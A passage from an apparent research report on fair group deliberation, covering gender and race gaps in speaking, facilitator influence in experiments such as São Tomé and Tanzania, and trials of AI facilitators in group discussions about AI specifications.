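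### Interruptions and neglected topics

Floor shares do not show how the other members responded to a speaker. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant went back to the recordings to study interruptions. They counted an interruption when two people's speech overlapped for at least half a second and the interrupter spoke for at least a second. They classed it as positive if it supported the speaker or completed their thought, and as negative if it raised an objection or changed the subject without acknowledging what the speaker had said.

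Under majority rule, excluding neutral interruptions, about 70% of the interruptions that lone women received from men were negative. In groups with four women, the figure was below 20%. Under unanimity, the number of women made no clear difference. The interruptions that men received did not change with the decision rule or the number of women.

Women in the minority mainly lacked encouragement. Under majority rule, they received positive interruptions at 40% of the rate for men in the same groups, while the rate of negative interruptions did not change significantly. Asking members to object less often would therefore do little for these women and could deprive the group of useful criticism.

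Women who received a more negative balance of interruptions also won fewer votes for influence. The researchers' model predicts that a woman who received only negative interruptions would get less than a third as many votes as one who received only positive ones. The relationship was weaker for men. Interruptions may have damaged women's standing, but members may also have interrupted more harshly when they already thought little of a speaker.

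The interruptions were difficult to classify. A second coder checked 248 of them, and agreement was 0.65 for positive interruptions and 0.53 for negative ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Mendelberg and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low, but argue that errors would tend to hide a pattern. That is true of random errors, but a coder who expected men to be hostile to women could create a pattern by mistake.

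The same recordings show which subjects the groups discussed. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert counted words about children, families, the poor and the needy, because surveys had found that American women give these subjects higher priority than men do. Women in the minority used 6.3 such words per 1,000 under majority rule and about 11 under unanimity. Women in the majority used 15 under majority rule.

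The decision rule also affected who raised these subjects. Among groups where men outnumbered women, a woman was the first to mention one of these subjects in 6% of groups under majority rule, compared with 31% under unanimity. The same problem could arise in a group discussing how a model should treat young users. If the members most concerned about children never mention them, the group's rule for the model may not mention them either.

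Each group also set a guaranteed minimum income. Under majority rule, groups with more women than men set it $3,580 higher than groups with more men than women. Under unanimity, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly. Mendelberg and colleagues take this as evidence that women's priorities influenced the decision when women were in the majority and the group decided by majority rule.

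Voting alone could have produced the same result. If women wanted a higher minimum income, a majority of women could vote for one without persuading anyone else. Under unanimity, either side could block a change, so the number of women would matter less. The researchers adjusted for the number of liberals in each group, but two liberals may want very different minimum incomes.

In majority-rule groups where men outnumbered women, the group set a lower minimum when women gave more attention to care than to money. This result is harder to explain by counting votes. It rests on few groups, but it suggests that raising a subject may not help if the others are unwilling to consider it.

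### Whether members should state their positions

Deliberative polls do not require a group decision, so they avoid the choice between majority and unanimity. The researchers who analysed twenty-one of these polls consider this one reason for the near-zero averages. Members of a group that must agree have a reason to go along with whichever view is gaining support.

They also credit two other features. Moderators discourage members from announcing which policy they favour, including by a show of hands, because a visible majority could pressure everyone else. Organisers randomly select participants and randomly assign them to groups, so that each group hears a wide range of opinions and information.

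All the polls shared these features, so comparing the polls cannot show which feature mattered. The researchers acknowledge that evidence on individual features is scarce. Random assignment also conflicts with the advice to match the number of women at a table to its decision rule.

*Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) describes a Finnish experiment on nuclear power that varied the task directly. Some groups decided by secret ballot and others wrote a common statement. The two methods did not differ systematically in how much opinions changed, but participants learned more when they had to write a statement.

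Their own experiment in Geneva tested how a discussion should begin. In March 2012, 122 students discussed whether foreigners who had lived in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. They met for 75 minutes in twelve groups of nine to eleven, without briefing papers or experts. Moderators only managed requests to speak. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three procedures:

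- **Position taken:** members stated and justified their positions in their opening remarks.
- **No position taken:** members only introduced themselves at the start, and then discussed the issue freely.
- **Reflection first:** members discussed relevant values, principles and facts for about 40 minutes, and then stated and justified their positions.

The table shows how support for foreigners' political rights changed on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column gives an estimate of how much a participant's change of opinion depended on the others in their discussion group. A value of 1 means that if the median opinion of the others was one point more favourable, the participant's opinion moved one point further in that direction.

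| Procedure | Average size of individual changes | Shift in average support | Gain in factual knowledge | Influence of the others' starting opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position taken | 1.03 | +0.02 | Significant | 0.17 |
| No position taken | 1.83 | −1.37 | Not significant | 1.14 |
| Reflection first | 1.20 | +0.07 | Significant | 0.49 |

Opinions changed most when members did not state positions at the start. This was also the only procedure in which other members' starting opinions had a statistically significant influence, and the only one without a significant gain in knowledge. Members who began by stating positions raised relevant considerations in 91% of their speeches, compared with 81% under each of the other procedures.

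Participants could submit recommendation forms as a whole group, as part of a group or alone, so fewer forms meant more agreement. The groups that began without positions submitted the fewest, ten compared with twelve and seventeen for the others. Baccaro and colleagues suspect that pressure to conform helped produce the changes of opinion. If so, a recommendation signed by everyone may be poor evidence that members weighed the arguments.

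Only four groups used each procedure, and everyone in a group faced nearly the same set of opinions. Each estimate of influence therefore depends largely on differences among four groups. Judging by the published standard errors, groups with no opening positions differed clearly from those that stated positions first, but not from those that reflected first.

People who stated a position may have been influenced less because they judged the arguments more independently, or because they avoided changing their minds in public. Baccaro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who publicly committed to a position tended to stick to it. A procedure that reduces conformity could also make members less responsive to good arguments.

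The Geneva researchers measured movement towards the middle opinion at the table, whoever held it, while the analysis of the polls measured movement towards the views of advantaged members. A group could conform strongly to its median without favouring men or the well educated, so the Geneva results do not necessarily conflict with the polls' practice of discouraging public positions.

The Geneva procedure also differed from that of deliberative polls. Members who stated a position in Geneva had to justify it, so the benefit may have come from the reasons rather than the positions. Members who started without positions had no briefing material to supply reasons, and they were free to declare positions later. Deliberative polls provide balanced material and discourage such declarations throughout. The Geneva experiment shows that postponing positions does not always prevent group pressure,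 but it does not refute the polls' practice.

Organisers of a discussion about an AI specification could ask members to write down their positions and reasons privately, and then open the discussion with the reasons. This might preserve independent views without tying anyone to a public stance. However, the Geneva researchers did not test private statements, and the racial gaps in the Phoenix juries arose even though jurors had privately recorded their preferences beforehand.

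### Online or in person, and how many people

In 2012, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality ran the Community Forum, a large comparison of discussion formats. Participants considered whether society should ever limit the health decisions of patients and doctors because of evidence about what works. Researchers randomly assigned 961 of them to one of four formats. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (Showers, Tindall and Davies, 2015) measured how evenly participants spoke, using a version of the Gini coefficient that reaches 1 when one person does all the talking in a group of any size.

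| Format | Average group size | Facilitation | Gini coefficient for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-hour meeting in person | 13 | Active | 0.35 |
| Two meetings in person, with an online text forum between them | 12 | Active at the meetings | 0.37 at the meetings; 0.70 on the forum |
| In-person panel over two and a half days | 24 | Active, with some unmoderated time | 0.45 |
| Four online voice sessions | 9.5 | Minimal, by students | 0.44 |

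Online voice discussion was about as unequal as the large panels and significantly less equal than the smaller meetings, although Showers and colleagues conclude that it was comparable to meeting in person. The text forum was the most unequal because many people never posted. Even among those who did, the coefficient was higher on the forum (0.47) than when the same people met in person (0.35). An optional forum is therefore a poor way to give quieter members a second chance to contribute.

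A forum may still help some women contribute more equally. Women who posted on the forum wrote about as much as the men who posted, but they spoke less than those men at the meetings. Among participants in general, women and men spoke about equally in most of the live formats, but women contributed fewer words in the two-hour meetings.

In the online voice sessions, white participants tended to say more and Black participants less, though the correlations were small (0.19 and −0.13). After the researchers adjusted for age and education, a gap remained online but not in the in-person formats. The online sessions also had the least facilitation, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the medium or the lack of active facilitation caused the gap. Moving a discussion online does not necessarily hide race or make it irrelevant.

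Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect these differences. Black participants tended to say less in most formats, but they rated three of the four formats as more equal than white participants did.

Talk was more unequal in larger groups in the two-hour meetings and the panels, but not in the other formats. The evidence on panels is limited because only 98 people took part, enough for about four panels. Even when everyone speaks for the same time, each person has less time in a larger group. In a two-hour meeting, an equal share is 24 minutes in a group of five but only about nine in a group of thirteen.

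Small groups, however, are more likely to include only one member of a given demographic, or none. If people from a pool that is half women are seated at random in groups of five, nearly one group in five will have one woman or none. In groups of twelve, fewer than one in 300 will. Larger groups help much less when a minority makes up a tenth of the pool, because most groups of twelve would still have one such member or none. Organisers could seat several minority members together at some tables, but other tables would then have none.

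### Separate groups for disadvantaged members

Separate groups extend this idea by letting people who share a disadvantage talk among themselves. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, women spoke for longer on average in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority. Men did not clearly benefit from all-male groups.

All-female groups also gave more positive responses to speakers. Negative interruptions still reduced the votes women received from others in these groups, but no longer lowered women's sense of their own influence. These groups set the most generous minimum incomes, averaging well above $30,000 under both decision rules. These results show that women discussed and decided differently without men present. Each participant joined only one group, so the results do not show whether the women could later persuade a mixed group.

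The SSRC essay describes a proposal by Karpowitz and Raphael to use separate groups before discussion in more diverse ones. For an AI specification, organisers might bring together people who use screen readers to discuss how a model should describe images. They could compare experiences, work out how to describe problems they had each faced alone and agree on a written list of concerns. A mixed group would then receive the list even if its only screen-reader user said little. The mixed group could still disregard the list, so the organisers would have to put it on the agenda.

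Separation also has drawbacks. Members hear fewer objections from outsiders, and the organisers must decide which disadvantage should define the group. An all-female group can still include a professor and a cleaner, so differences in status can remain. A specification applies to many kinds of user, so people who would be affected differently need to scrutinise a separate group's proposals. Separate discussion is therefore more useful as preparation for a mixed group than as a substitute for one.

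### Private ballots or a shared text

Secret ballots did not make the discussions equal in the experiment on women and men. Every group voted secretly, yet lone women under majority rule still had only 13% of the speaking time. A secret ballot also can't restore an option that nobody discussed, because the vote comes after the discussion.

A ballot also leaves part of an AI specification unwritten. Suppose participants answer privately, and most agree that a model may discuss drug doses without first sending the user to a doctor. The developer cannot learn from their answers what the model should do when the user is a child or the amount could be fatal. If participants do not write those exceptions, the organisers, the developer's staff or an AI mediator must.

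If participants write the rule together, they keep control of the exceptions but face the pressures that a ballot avoids. According to the SSRC essay, unanimity may also take longer and favour people who strongly prefer the status quo. When a developer already has a specification, that text is the status quo, and it stays in place if the group deadlocks. Majority rule stops one person from deadlocking the group, but it lets the largest faction decide which exceptions matter.

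Organisers could have several groups draft rules, then ask all participants to vote privately on every draft. A dominant member could still shape one draft, but that draft would have to compete with others and win votes from people who had never heard that member speak. None of these experiments tested this sequence. Someone would also have to reconcile popular drafts that contradicted each other, which would give that person some of the power over wording that the procedure was meant to leave with the participants.

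## What human facilitators correct and what they introduce

The groups in the experiment on women and men talked without an active moderator, and the Phoenix juries had only a foreperson they chose themselves. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls usually give each table a facilitator, who manages the conversation and should not take sides. A facilitator can make room for a quiet member when the others would not. But the facilitator also decides who speaks next and often what goes on the flip chart, and so may have more control over the result than any talkative member.

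### An hour at the table

Suppose the five people discussing drug doses have an hour and a facilitator. She starts with a round in which each member speaks for a minute without interruption. She then lists people as they raise their hands and calls on them in order, moving anyone who has said little to the front. When a member talks for more than two minutes, she asks him to finish. Halfway through the hour, she asks a woman who has been silent since the first round whether she wants to add anything. She restates complicated points in a sentence and checks with the speaker that she has understood. In the last ten minutes, she writes the group's points on a sheet and reads them aloud.

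Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, explain that equality requires both access to the floor and a full hearing. Jurors of colour in the Phoenix experiment seem to have lacked both. A speaking queue can help with access, but it cannot make anyone respond to what a person says. Uptake refers to whether the group discusses a contribution or includes it in the result.

| Technique | Effect on floor share | Effect on uptake | How a facilitator could steer with it |
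|---|---|---|---|
| Opening round | Small, because it is short | Puts everyone's concerns to the group early | Wording the opening question |
| Speaking queue | Stops quick talkers from filling every gap | Little, and it can separate a reply from the point it answers | Moving people up or down the list |
| Inviting silent members | Raises the lowest shares | Little, unless others respond | Choosing whom to invite, and when |
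| Limiting long turns | Lowers the highest shares | Can cut off a story before its point is clear | Enforcing the limit unevenly |
| Restating | Adds to the facilitator's own speaking time | Can rescue a hesitant or unusual point | Changing a point's meaning or strength |
| Recording points | None | Determines what reaches the drafting stage | Omitting, merging or reordering points |

The opening round takes only five minutes of the hour, so one person could still talk for most of the rest. It may help more by showing the group what each member cares about before anyone sets the agenda. The Geneva experiment suggests that having members state their positions and reasons in turn can also make them less likely to follow the rest of the group.

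### Groups with and without facilitation

Researchers have rarely tested these techniques separately, but Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested a speaking rule. In 2007, 107 Yale students in 24 groups discussed the writing requirements for their politics course for 15 minutes, voted by secret ballot, and then did the same for the exams. The votes were binding on the whole class. Every group had a moderator. In some groups, chosen at random, nobody could speak for more than a minute at a time, and everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. With four or five students in most groups, the first round could take up about a third of the discussion.

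The rule raised the vote for the less popular writing requirement by about 17 percentage points. In the discussion of exams, votes shifted towards the less popular option by about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The votes don't show whether the rule made speaking time more equal. The results are also less certain than they appear, because the researchers assigned the rule to whole groups but analysed the students as if they were independent.

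Spada and Vreeland summarise three other experiments. Fulwider randomly assigned moderators to some groups and found that opinions were more likely to change in those groups. Pierce, Neeley and Budziak found that neutral moderators made a discussion seem fairer to participants. Farrar and colleagues found no robust difference in policy views between groups with active and passive moderators. None of these results shows that facilitation reduced unequal influence. People may change their minds out of deference, and a discussion may seem fairer than it is, as it did to some participants in the US health agency's Community Forum.

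Experiments in Finland give better evidence that rules can restrain a group. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports an experiment on attitudes to a linguistic minority. Researchers divided participants into supporters and opponents, then randomly assigned them to talk freely or under deliberative norms. Opinions became more extreme only in the free discussions. In *Samtal om svenskan* (2018), Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues studied discussion rules combined with moderation, and noted that systematic studies of rules and facilitation were still scarce. Even where such measures prevent polarization, a group could still follow its most confident member.

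There is less evidence from real assemblies. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, reviews research on what happens inside them and calls facilitators crucial because they can help less confident people speak. Lindell also acknowledges that much of the research relies on experiments and that researchers need to study more real forums.

The observational studies in the review are only indirectly about facilitation. Thompson and colleagues followed three citizens' juries in Scotland. Jurors' opinions changed most during the information phase, which combined expert presentations, small-group discussion and questions to the experts, and changed less during the later reflection and deliberation. If that is typical, a facilitator who makes the final discussion fair may be too late to correct a slanted briefing.

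Muradova's research on the Irish citizens' assembly found that personal stories, combined with rational argument, helped members imagine other people's perspectives. A facilitator who enforces a time limit too strictly could lose that benefit. Facilitators also cannot make up for absent people. In a Finnish study of discussions on immigration, having an immigrant in the group affected the others' opinions, and the researchers thought the small number of immigrants helped explain a shift against immigration.

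None of these studies compared facilitated and unfacilitated tables within an assembly. *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology* criticises researchers for judging deliberation by its conditions instead of by the conversation itself. An organiser who reports only that every table had a trained facilitator makes the same mistake.

### The São Tomé experiment

The best-known evidence that facilitators can steer a result comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off Central Africa. Citizens met around the country to discuss national economic priorities, including the use of oil revenue. Public officials and prominent members of civil society led the discussions. Organisers assigned these leaders to meetings at random, and some led several. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used this random assignment to estimate how much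 a meeting's answers depended on its leader.

On many questions, the leader accounted for more than a third of the variation between meetings. Statisticians call this proportion R². To show what it implies, Humphreys and colleagues imagine a choice between two options. Let *q* be the probability that a group would choose the first option if left alone, and α the share of leaders who prefer that option. When a leader dislikes the group's choice, β is the probability that the leader can reverse it. The proportion of variation that leaders explain is then:

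R² = α(1 − α)β² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* = (1 − β)*q* + βα

Here *p* is the overall probability that a meeting reports the first option. R² cannot exceed β, so an R² of one third means that leaders can reverse an unwelcome choice at least a third of the time. If leaders and groups are both evenly divided, R² equals β², and an R² of one third means that leaders succeed about 58% of the time.

Luck also affects estimates from real meetings, since some of the study's roughly 30 to 40 leaders would have had unusual meetings by chance. If 35 leaders had each run four meetings, for example, chance alone would produce an R² of about 0.24. The headline figure may therefore exaggerate the leaders' influence, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. After the researchers allowed for differences between locations, the leaders' effects were significant at the 10% level on nine of twelve questions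 and at the 5% level on seven. If leaders had no effect, about one question in twelve would reach the 10% level.

Leaders' personal characteristics mattered on some questions. In a stricter test that averaged the results of each leader's meetings, the leader's sex still made a clear difference on two issues, and age did on another two, explaining 10% to 20% of the variation. According to Spada and Vreeland, the groups' answers were also correlated with the leaders' own preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups could have influenced the leaders. Humphreys and colleagues think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

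The leaders might have persuaded people, made them reluctant to disagree aloud, or misreported what they said. The experiment could not fully separate these explanations because the same person moderated the meeting and reported its answers. Average individual opinions did not change significantly on any question except the preferred tax rate, which fell from 16% to 11%. But leaders could have changed people's minds in opposite directions, leaving the average almost the same.

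Every meeting had a leader, so the experiment measured only differences between leaders. If all the leaders had pushed their groups in the same direction, that shared effect would not have shown up in R². An AI developer that trained all its facilitators to favour the current specification could likewise find no difference between tables.

### Open advocacy and quieter steering

The Yale experiment tested a more limited kind of influence. In some groups, the moderator read a short statement supporting one option at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion. The moderator also nodded when students agreed with that option and shook their head when students disagreed. In other groups, the moderator read neutral statements at the same points.

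With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing requirement. Support was about 20 points higher when the moderator backed it and about 14 points lower when the moderator backed the alternative. In the discussion of exams, a moderator's backing for the less popular option lowered the vote for the other option by about 20 points. Some moderators said they felt paralysed by the script and thought it limited their influence. There were few groups, and graduate students may have had unusual authority over undergraduates, but the experiment shows that a facilitator can affect a vote without being forceful.

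The moderators gave both an opinion and an argument, so Spada and Vreeland could not tell which mattered more. They cite laboratory experiments by Park in which moderators were more persuasive when participants saw them as more expert. An employee of an AI developer would probably have that advantage in a discussion of how the company's model should behave.

Facilitators can also steer a discussion without expressing an opinion. A facilitator who asks "When should a model send someone to a doctor?" assumes that it sometimes should, while one who asks "What may an adult ask about their own medicine?" starts from the user's freedom. Restating a contribution can change it too. When the woman whose father halved his pills tells her story, the facilitator might say, "So you want the model to check that people understand." That summary is useful for writing a rule, but she might have wanted the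 model to refuse. She could object when the facilitator asks whether the summary is right, but people who defer to a professor may also defer to the facilitator.

When facilitators choose whom to call on, treating people equally can conflict with treating positions equally. Suppose two people at a table support a rule and eight oppose it. If the facilitator alternates between the two sides and all turns are the same length, each supporter speaks four times as long as each opponent. If everyone speaks for the same time, opponents get 80% of the speaking time. Lindell cites an argument by Dryzek and Niemeyer that a forum should represent every critical viewpoint, regardless of how many people hold it. That argument favours alternating. An organiser who wants the final opinions to reflect the population might prefer equal time for each person. Either choice could affect the result, so the organiser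 should make it before knowing who supports what.

These quieter methods still need testing. Spada and Vreeland suggest adapting their experiment to study body language and framing.

### Whether training, scripts and rotation contain it

A deliberative poll in Tanzania tested whether facilitators are inevitably as influential as the leaders in São Tomé were. In April 2015, about 370 people from a nationally representative sample spent two days in Dar es Salaam discussing what to do with the country's natural gas. They met in 25 groups of about 15, reshuffled once, with both participants and facilitators assigned at random. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) report in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* that facilitators were told to encourage people to speak and never to give their own opinions. Groups did not have to agree, and participants answered the final questions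 privately by phone weeks later.

The facilitators' opinions had almost no relationship with how participants answered afterwards. When a facilitator was one point more favourable to a policy on the study's standardised scale, participants ended up 0.023 points more favourable on average (standard error 0.026), so an effect larger than about 0.07 is unlikely. The starting opinions of men, richer members and educated members had no significant effect on the other members either, but those estimates had standard errors of about 0.12 to 0.16, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

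Facilitators' and independent note-takers' reports on the discussions closely matched the participants' private answers. But in one of the two sets of reports, a facilitator's support for a policy was associated with a significantly less favourable account of the discussion. Sandefur and colleagues write that there was no relationship, and their text and table differ on who wrote which set. If facilitators wrote the set with the association, they may have overcorrected for their own opinions. Reports can therefore need checking even when a facilitator has not changed anyone's mind.

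The contrast with São Tomé is encouraging, but the Tanzanian poll differed in several ways. Its facilitators had stricter instructions, its groups did not need a shared answer, and its results came directly from participants. The poll supports this combination of safeguards but does not show that training alone would have been enough. The phone interviews might also have missed influence that wore off within weeks. If an assembly votes on a rule at the end of the meeting, even short-lived influence could affect the rule's text.

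Scripts can make facilitators behave more alike and prevent improvised bias, but they also spread any bias in their own wording to every table. Spada and Vreeland found no individual differences among their twelve moderators, probably because they all followed scripts. Those scripts also contained the arguments that changed students' votes.

Rotating facilitators between tables has a similar limit. Suppose nine facilitators each move their groups' average opinion by a typical 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the directions are unrelated, the error in the average across all nine would typically be about 0.02. If they all move opinion in the same direction, the error stays at 0.06, however often they change tables.

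### When an AI developer pays for the discussion

A developer that hosts a discussion of its own AI specification has an interest in the outcome. It may prefer rules that are easy to train a model to follow or that leave the existing text unchanged. A facilitator who hopes for another contract may favour those rules even if the developer never asks them to.

The developer should script the decisions that can be the same at every table, including the opening question, the time limits, the speaking order and what a facilitator may say about the current specification. The script should forbid facilitators from expressing opinions, even by nodding or shaking their heads. People outside the company, including critics and people the rule would affect, should approve the script. In Tanzania, the panel that approved the briefing video included researchers, industry representatives, civil society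 leaders and politicians from the three main parties. For a rule on drug doses, a similar panel might include pharmacists, patients and caregivers.

Even with a script, facilitators have to use their judgement when they restate a point or interrupt someone. They should record contributions in the speaker's own words beside any summary. Members could then privately mark whether the record includes their point, which is easier than contradicting the facilitator in front of the group. The developer should publish the script before the event. Afterwards, it should publish the tables' original notes without names, list any departures from the script, and disclose any previous work the facilitators did for the company.

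An independent body should choose, train and pay the facilitators, assign them to tables and handle complaints. The developer could pay this body in full before the discussion begins, so that payment does not depend on whether the developer likes the result. The developer's engineers could answer technical questions in a session that everyone attends, but they should not facilitate tables or write the summaries.

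Participants could also facilitate their own table discussions. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* treats facilitation as a skill that assemblies can develop, and warns against outsourcing it to software. Self-facilitation would reduce the developer's control, but groups may choose members who already have an advantage, as the Phoenix juries did with their forepersons. Drawing lots for a new facilitator each session would avoid that, although inexperienced facilitators might find it harder to restrain a dominant speaker.

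In a large process, the independent body can test for steering by randomly assigning each facilitator to several groups on the same topic. The Tanzanian facilitators led only one session on each topic, so Sandefur and colleagues could not separate a facilitator's effect from that of the group. Two organisations could each train half the facilitators, which might reveal a bias that one course had given all its trainees. An assembly of forty people has too few tables for either comparison, but its organisers could have a different facilitator lead each session and assign the final record to someone who had not run a table.

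## AI facilitators in live discussion

The independent body that trains and assigns human facilitators could give some of their work to software. An AI facilitator manages turns, prompts members or summarises during a live discussion. It applies time limits equally to a professor and a cleaner. It also costs little to run in hundreds of groups at once, but any fault in it then appears in all of them.

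Some of these systems follow fixed rules about turn-taking. Others use a language model that reads the conversation and writes messages to the group. Related tools coach people privately before or after they meet.

| Tool | When it acts | Information it uses | What participants see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-management software | At fixed times, or when someone presses a button | Who has asked to speak, how long each person has been silent, and sometimes a live transcript | A queue, a countdown and private prompts |
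| Language model in the group | When a model rates a message as likely to help | The conversation so far and the organisers' instructions | Messages to everyone or to one member |
| Coaching tool | Before or after the discussion | A private exchange with one person, and sometimes speaking times and colleagues' comments | Questions and personal goals, with no AI speaking in the discussion |

### Queues, timers and prompts

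Meta's forums on generative AI and AI agents used an online platform that Stanford built for deliberative polls. More than 30,000 people had taken part in discussions on the platform by the end of 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). A discussion room usually holds 8 to 15 people and has no human moderator.

Each participant's microphone is off until they press a button to request the floor. If nobody is speaking, they can start immediately and have 45 seconds. Otherwise, they join a queue that everyone can see. Someone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. They must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again.

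These rules limit the length of a turn, but not a person's total speaking time. If only three people in a room of ten keep pressing the button, they can take up the whole discussion. The developers also considered a weighted queue, which they found slightly more equitable, but the visible queue did better in early testing because the weighted one was more opaque.

The platform encourages quieter members with prompts. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a prompt. A person who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which a program picks at random from up to 20 prepared texts. Some texts include the person's name, and others quote the argument on the agenda that the room has discussed least. Software uses a live transcript to estimate which argument that is. It also flags possibly abusive speech, but a human supervisor decides what to do about it. The platform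 doesn't summarise what people say.

The software skips some prompts at random, so researchers can measure their effect. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) compared 27,899 sent prompts with 5,222 skipped ones. Participants requested to speak within 30 seconds in 10.4% of cases when a prompt was sent and 6.4% when it was skipped, or about one extra request for every 25 prompts sent. About 15% of first prompts were followed by a request, but a fourth prompt was no more effective than a skipped one. GPT-4 rated contributions after sent prompts about as highly as those after skipped prompts, so the extra contributions were probably not filler.

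This is good evidence that a prompt can get people to speak sooner. Some of them might have spoken a minute later anyway, and the comparison did not cover total speaking time. One extra 45-second turn would also do little to close a large gap in speaking time.

Kim found that men still spoke 34% to 54% longer than women at the event this platform hosted. Every room there used the software, so the finding doesn't show whether the software narrowed the gaps. To find out, an organiser would need to randomly assign some rooms to talk without the queue and prompts.

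Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong describe a trial in Finland in which Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. That suggests the software can replace a human moderator without changing the overall result much, but it doesn't show whether people shared speaking time equally.

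### Language models that speak in the group

A language model can respond to what people say, so it can do more than time speakers. Researchers often test this kind of facilitation with a hidden-profile task, in which each member has some facts that the others lack and the group can find the best option only by combining them. The task lets researchers measure how silence harms a group's decision, because a quiet member may have the missing fact.

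*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o raised the engagement of the least active members, and the groups shared more information. But neither human nor AI facilitation significantly improved the decision. The human facilitators were participants given the role, so the experiment does not compare GPT-4o with trained professionals.

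A later system improved decisions without making talk more equal. In the experiment that Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, describe, 138 groups of three chose the best of three job candidates by text chat. The facilitator worked in four steps:

1. The system checked the chat every ten seconds for new messages.
2. When it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible actions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. It could summarise, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast.
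3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message.
4. If someone had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

The model could read the chat but not the candidates' ratings. In some groups it posted messages publicly, and in others it sent them to each member privately. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, while 26 of 46 did with either version. Members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate with the public version and 1.7 without a facilitator.

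The number of words each member wrote was similarly unequal in all the groups. The facilitator may have drawn a useful fact out of a quiet member without changing who wrote most, which would be enough for this task.

The better decisions may also be partly due to more agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were more than four times as high with a facilitator. A group discussing an AI specification has no correct answer to check against, so if an AI facilitator made unanimity more common, nobody could tell from the vote whether the members had pooled what they knew or had given in sooner.

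### Giving money to charity

A task without a correct answer comes closer to a discussion of values. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss charity donations over three rounds. In each round, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes and privately divided the budget again. The researchers donated $7,200 based on the answers, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

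The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators under the same short instructions. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that followed a list of principles. The list described common failures of discussion, such as agreeing without giving reasons, and how to respond to each.

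Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100. Members also did not participate more equally with a facilitator. The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-based one.

Participants nevertheless preferred to have a facilitator. When asked why, 90 people who preferred the summarising version and 106 who preferred the principles-based version mentioned inclusion. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the ratings participants gave straight after each round complicate that account. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings for feeling heard averaged 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. People seem to have valued a facilitator's efforts to include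 everyone when they compared the rounds afterwards, even though they had felt no more included at the time.

The facilitators also appear to have changed where the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based version than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising version. An average charity received a third of each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share.

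The researchers had not set out to test this, so the result is exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators allowed 18 comparisons, but the p-value was below 0.001 and would remain significant after a strict correction for that number. Two other problems are more serious. The comparison used final allocations instead of changes, so the difference could partly reflect people who liked the charity less to begin with. Group members had also just talked to one another, and if the test treated their answers as independent, the result looks more certain than it is.

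Looking for an explanation in the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues noticed that the facilitators often repeated one participant's proposed split of the money, including unusual splits. A number in an official-looking summary can become the starting point for everyone else. If that happened here, the result need not reflect any bias in the model about women's charities. The model would have given one person's proposal extra weight by repeating it, much as dominant members give their own proposals extra weight by talking more.

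### A facilitator that writes its own rules

The facilitators in the charity studies followed instructions written by researchers. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GUIDE, that develops its instructions from recorded conversations. The researchers first collected 432 conversations among groups of three. Each group held an open discussion, negotiated over money and tried to agree on a charity, with an AI facilitator that had separate hand-written instructions for each task.

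GUIDE starts with an empty playbook and revises it repeatedly:

1. A model reads a batch of conversations, together with the participants' ratings and the results, and draws lessons from them.
2. A model uses the lessons to add, edit, merge or delete rules in the playbook.
3. At selected moments in other conversations, a facilitator model responds once under the new playbook and once under the previous one. Each response is either a message or silence, and it cites the rules behind it.
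4. A judge model picks the better response without being told which playbook produced it.
5. The system records whether each cited rule helped or did harm, removes rules that keep doing harm or go unused, and uses the judge's criticisms in the next revision.

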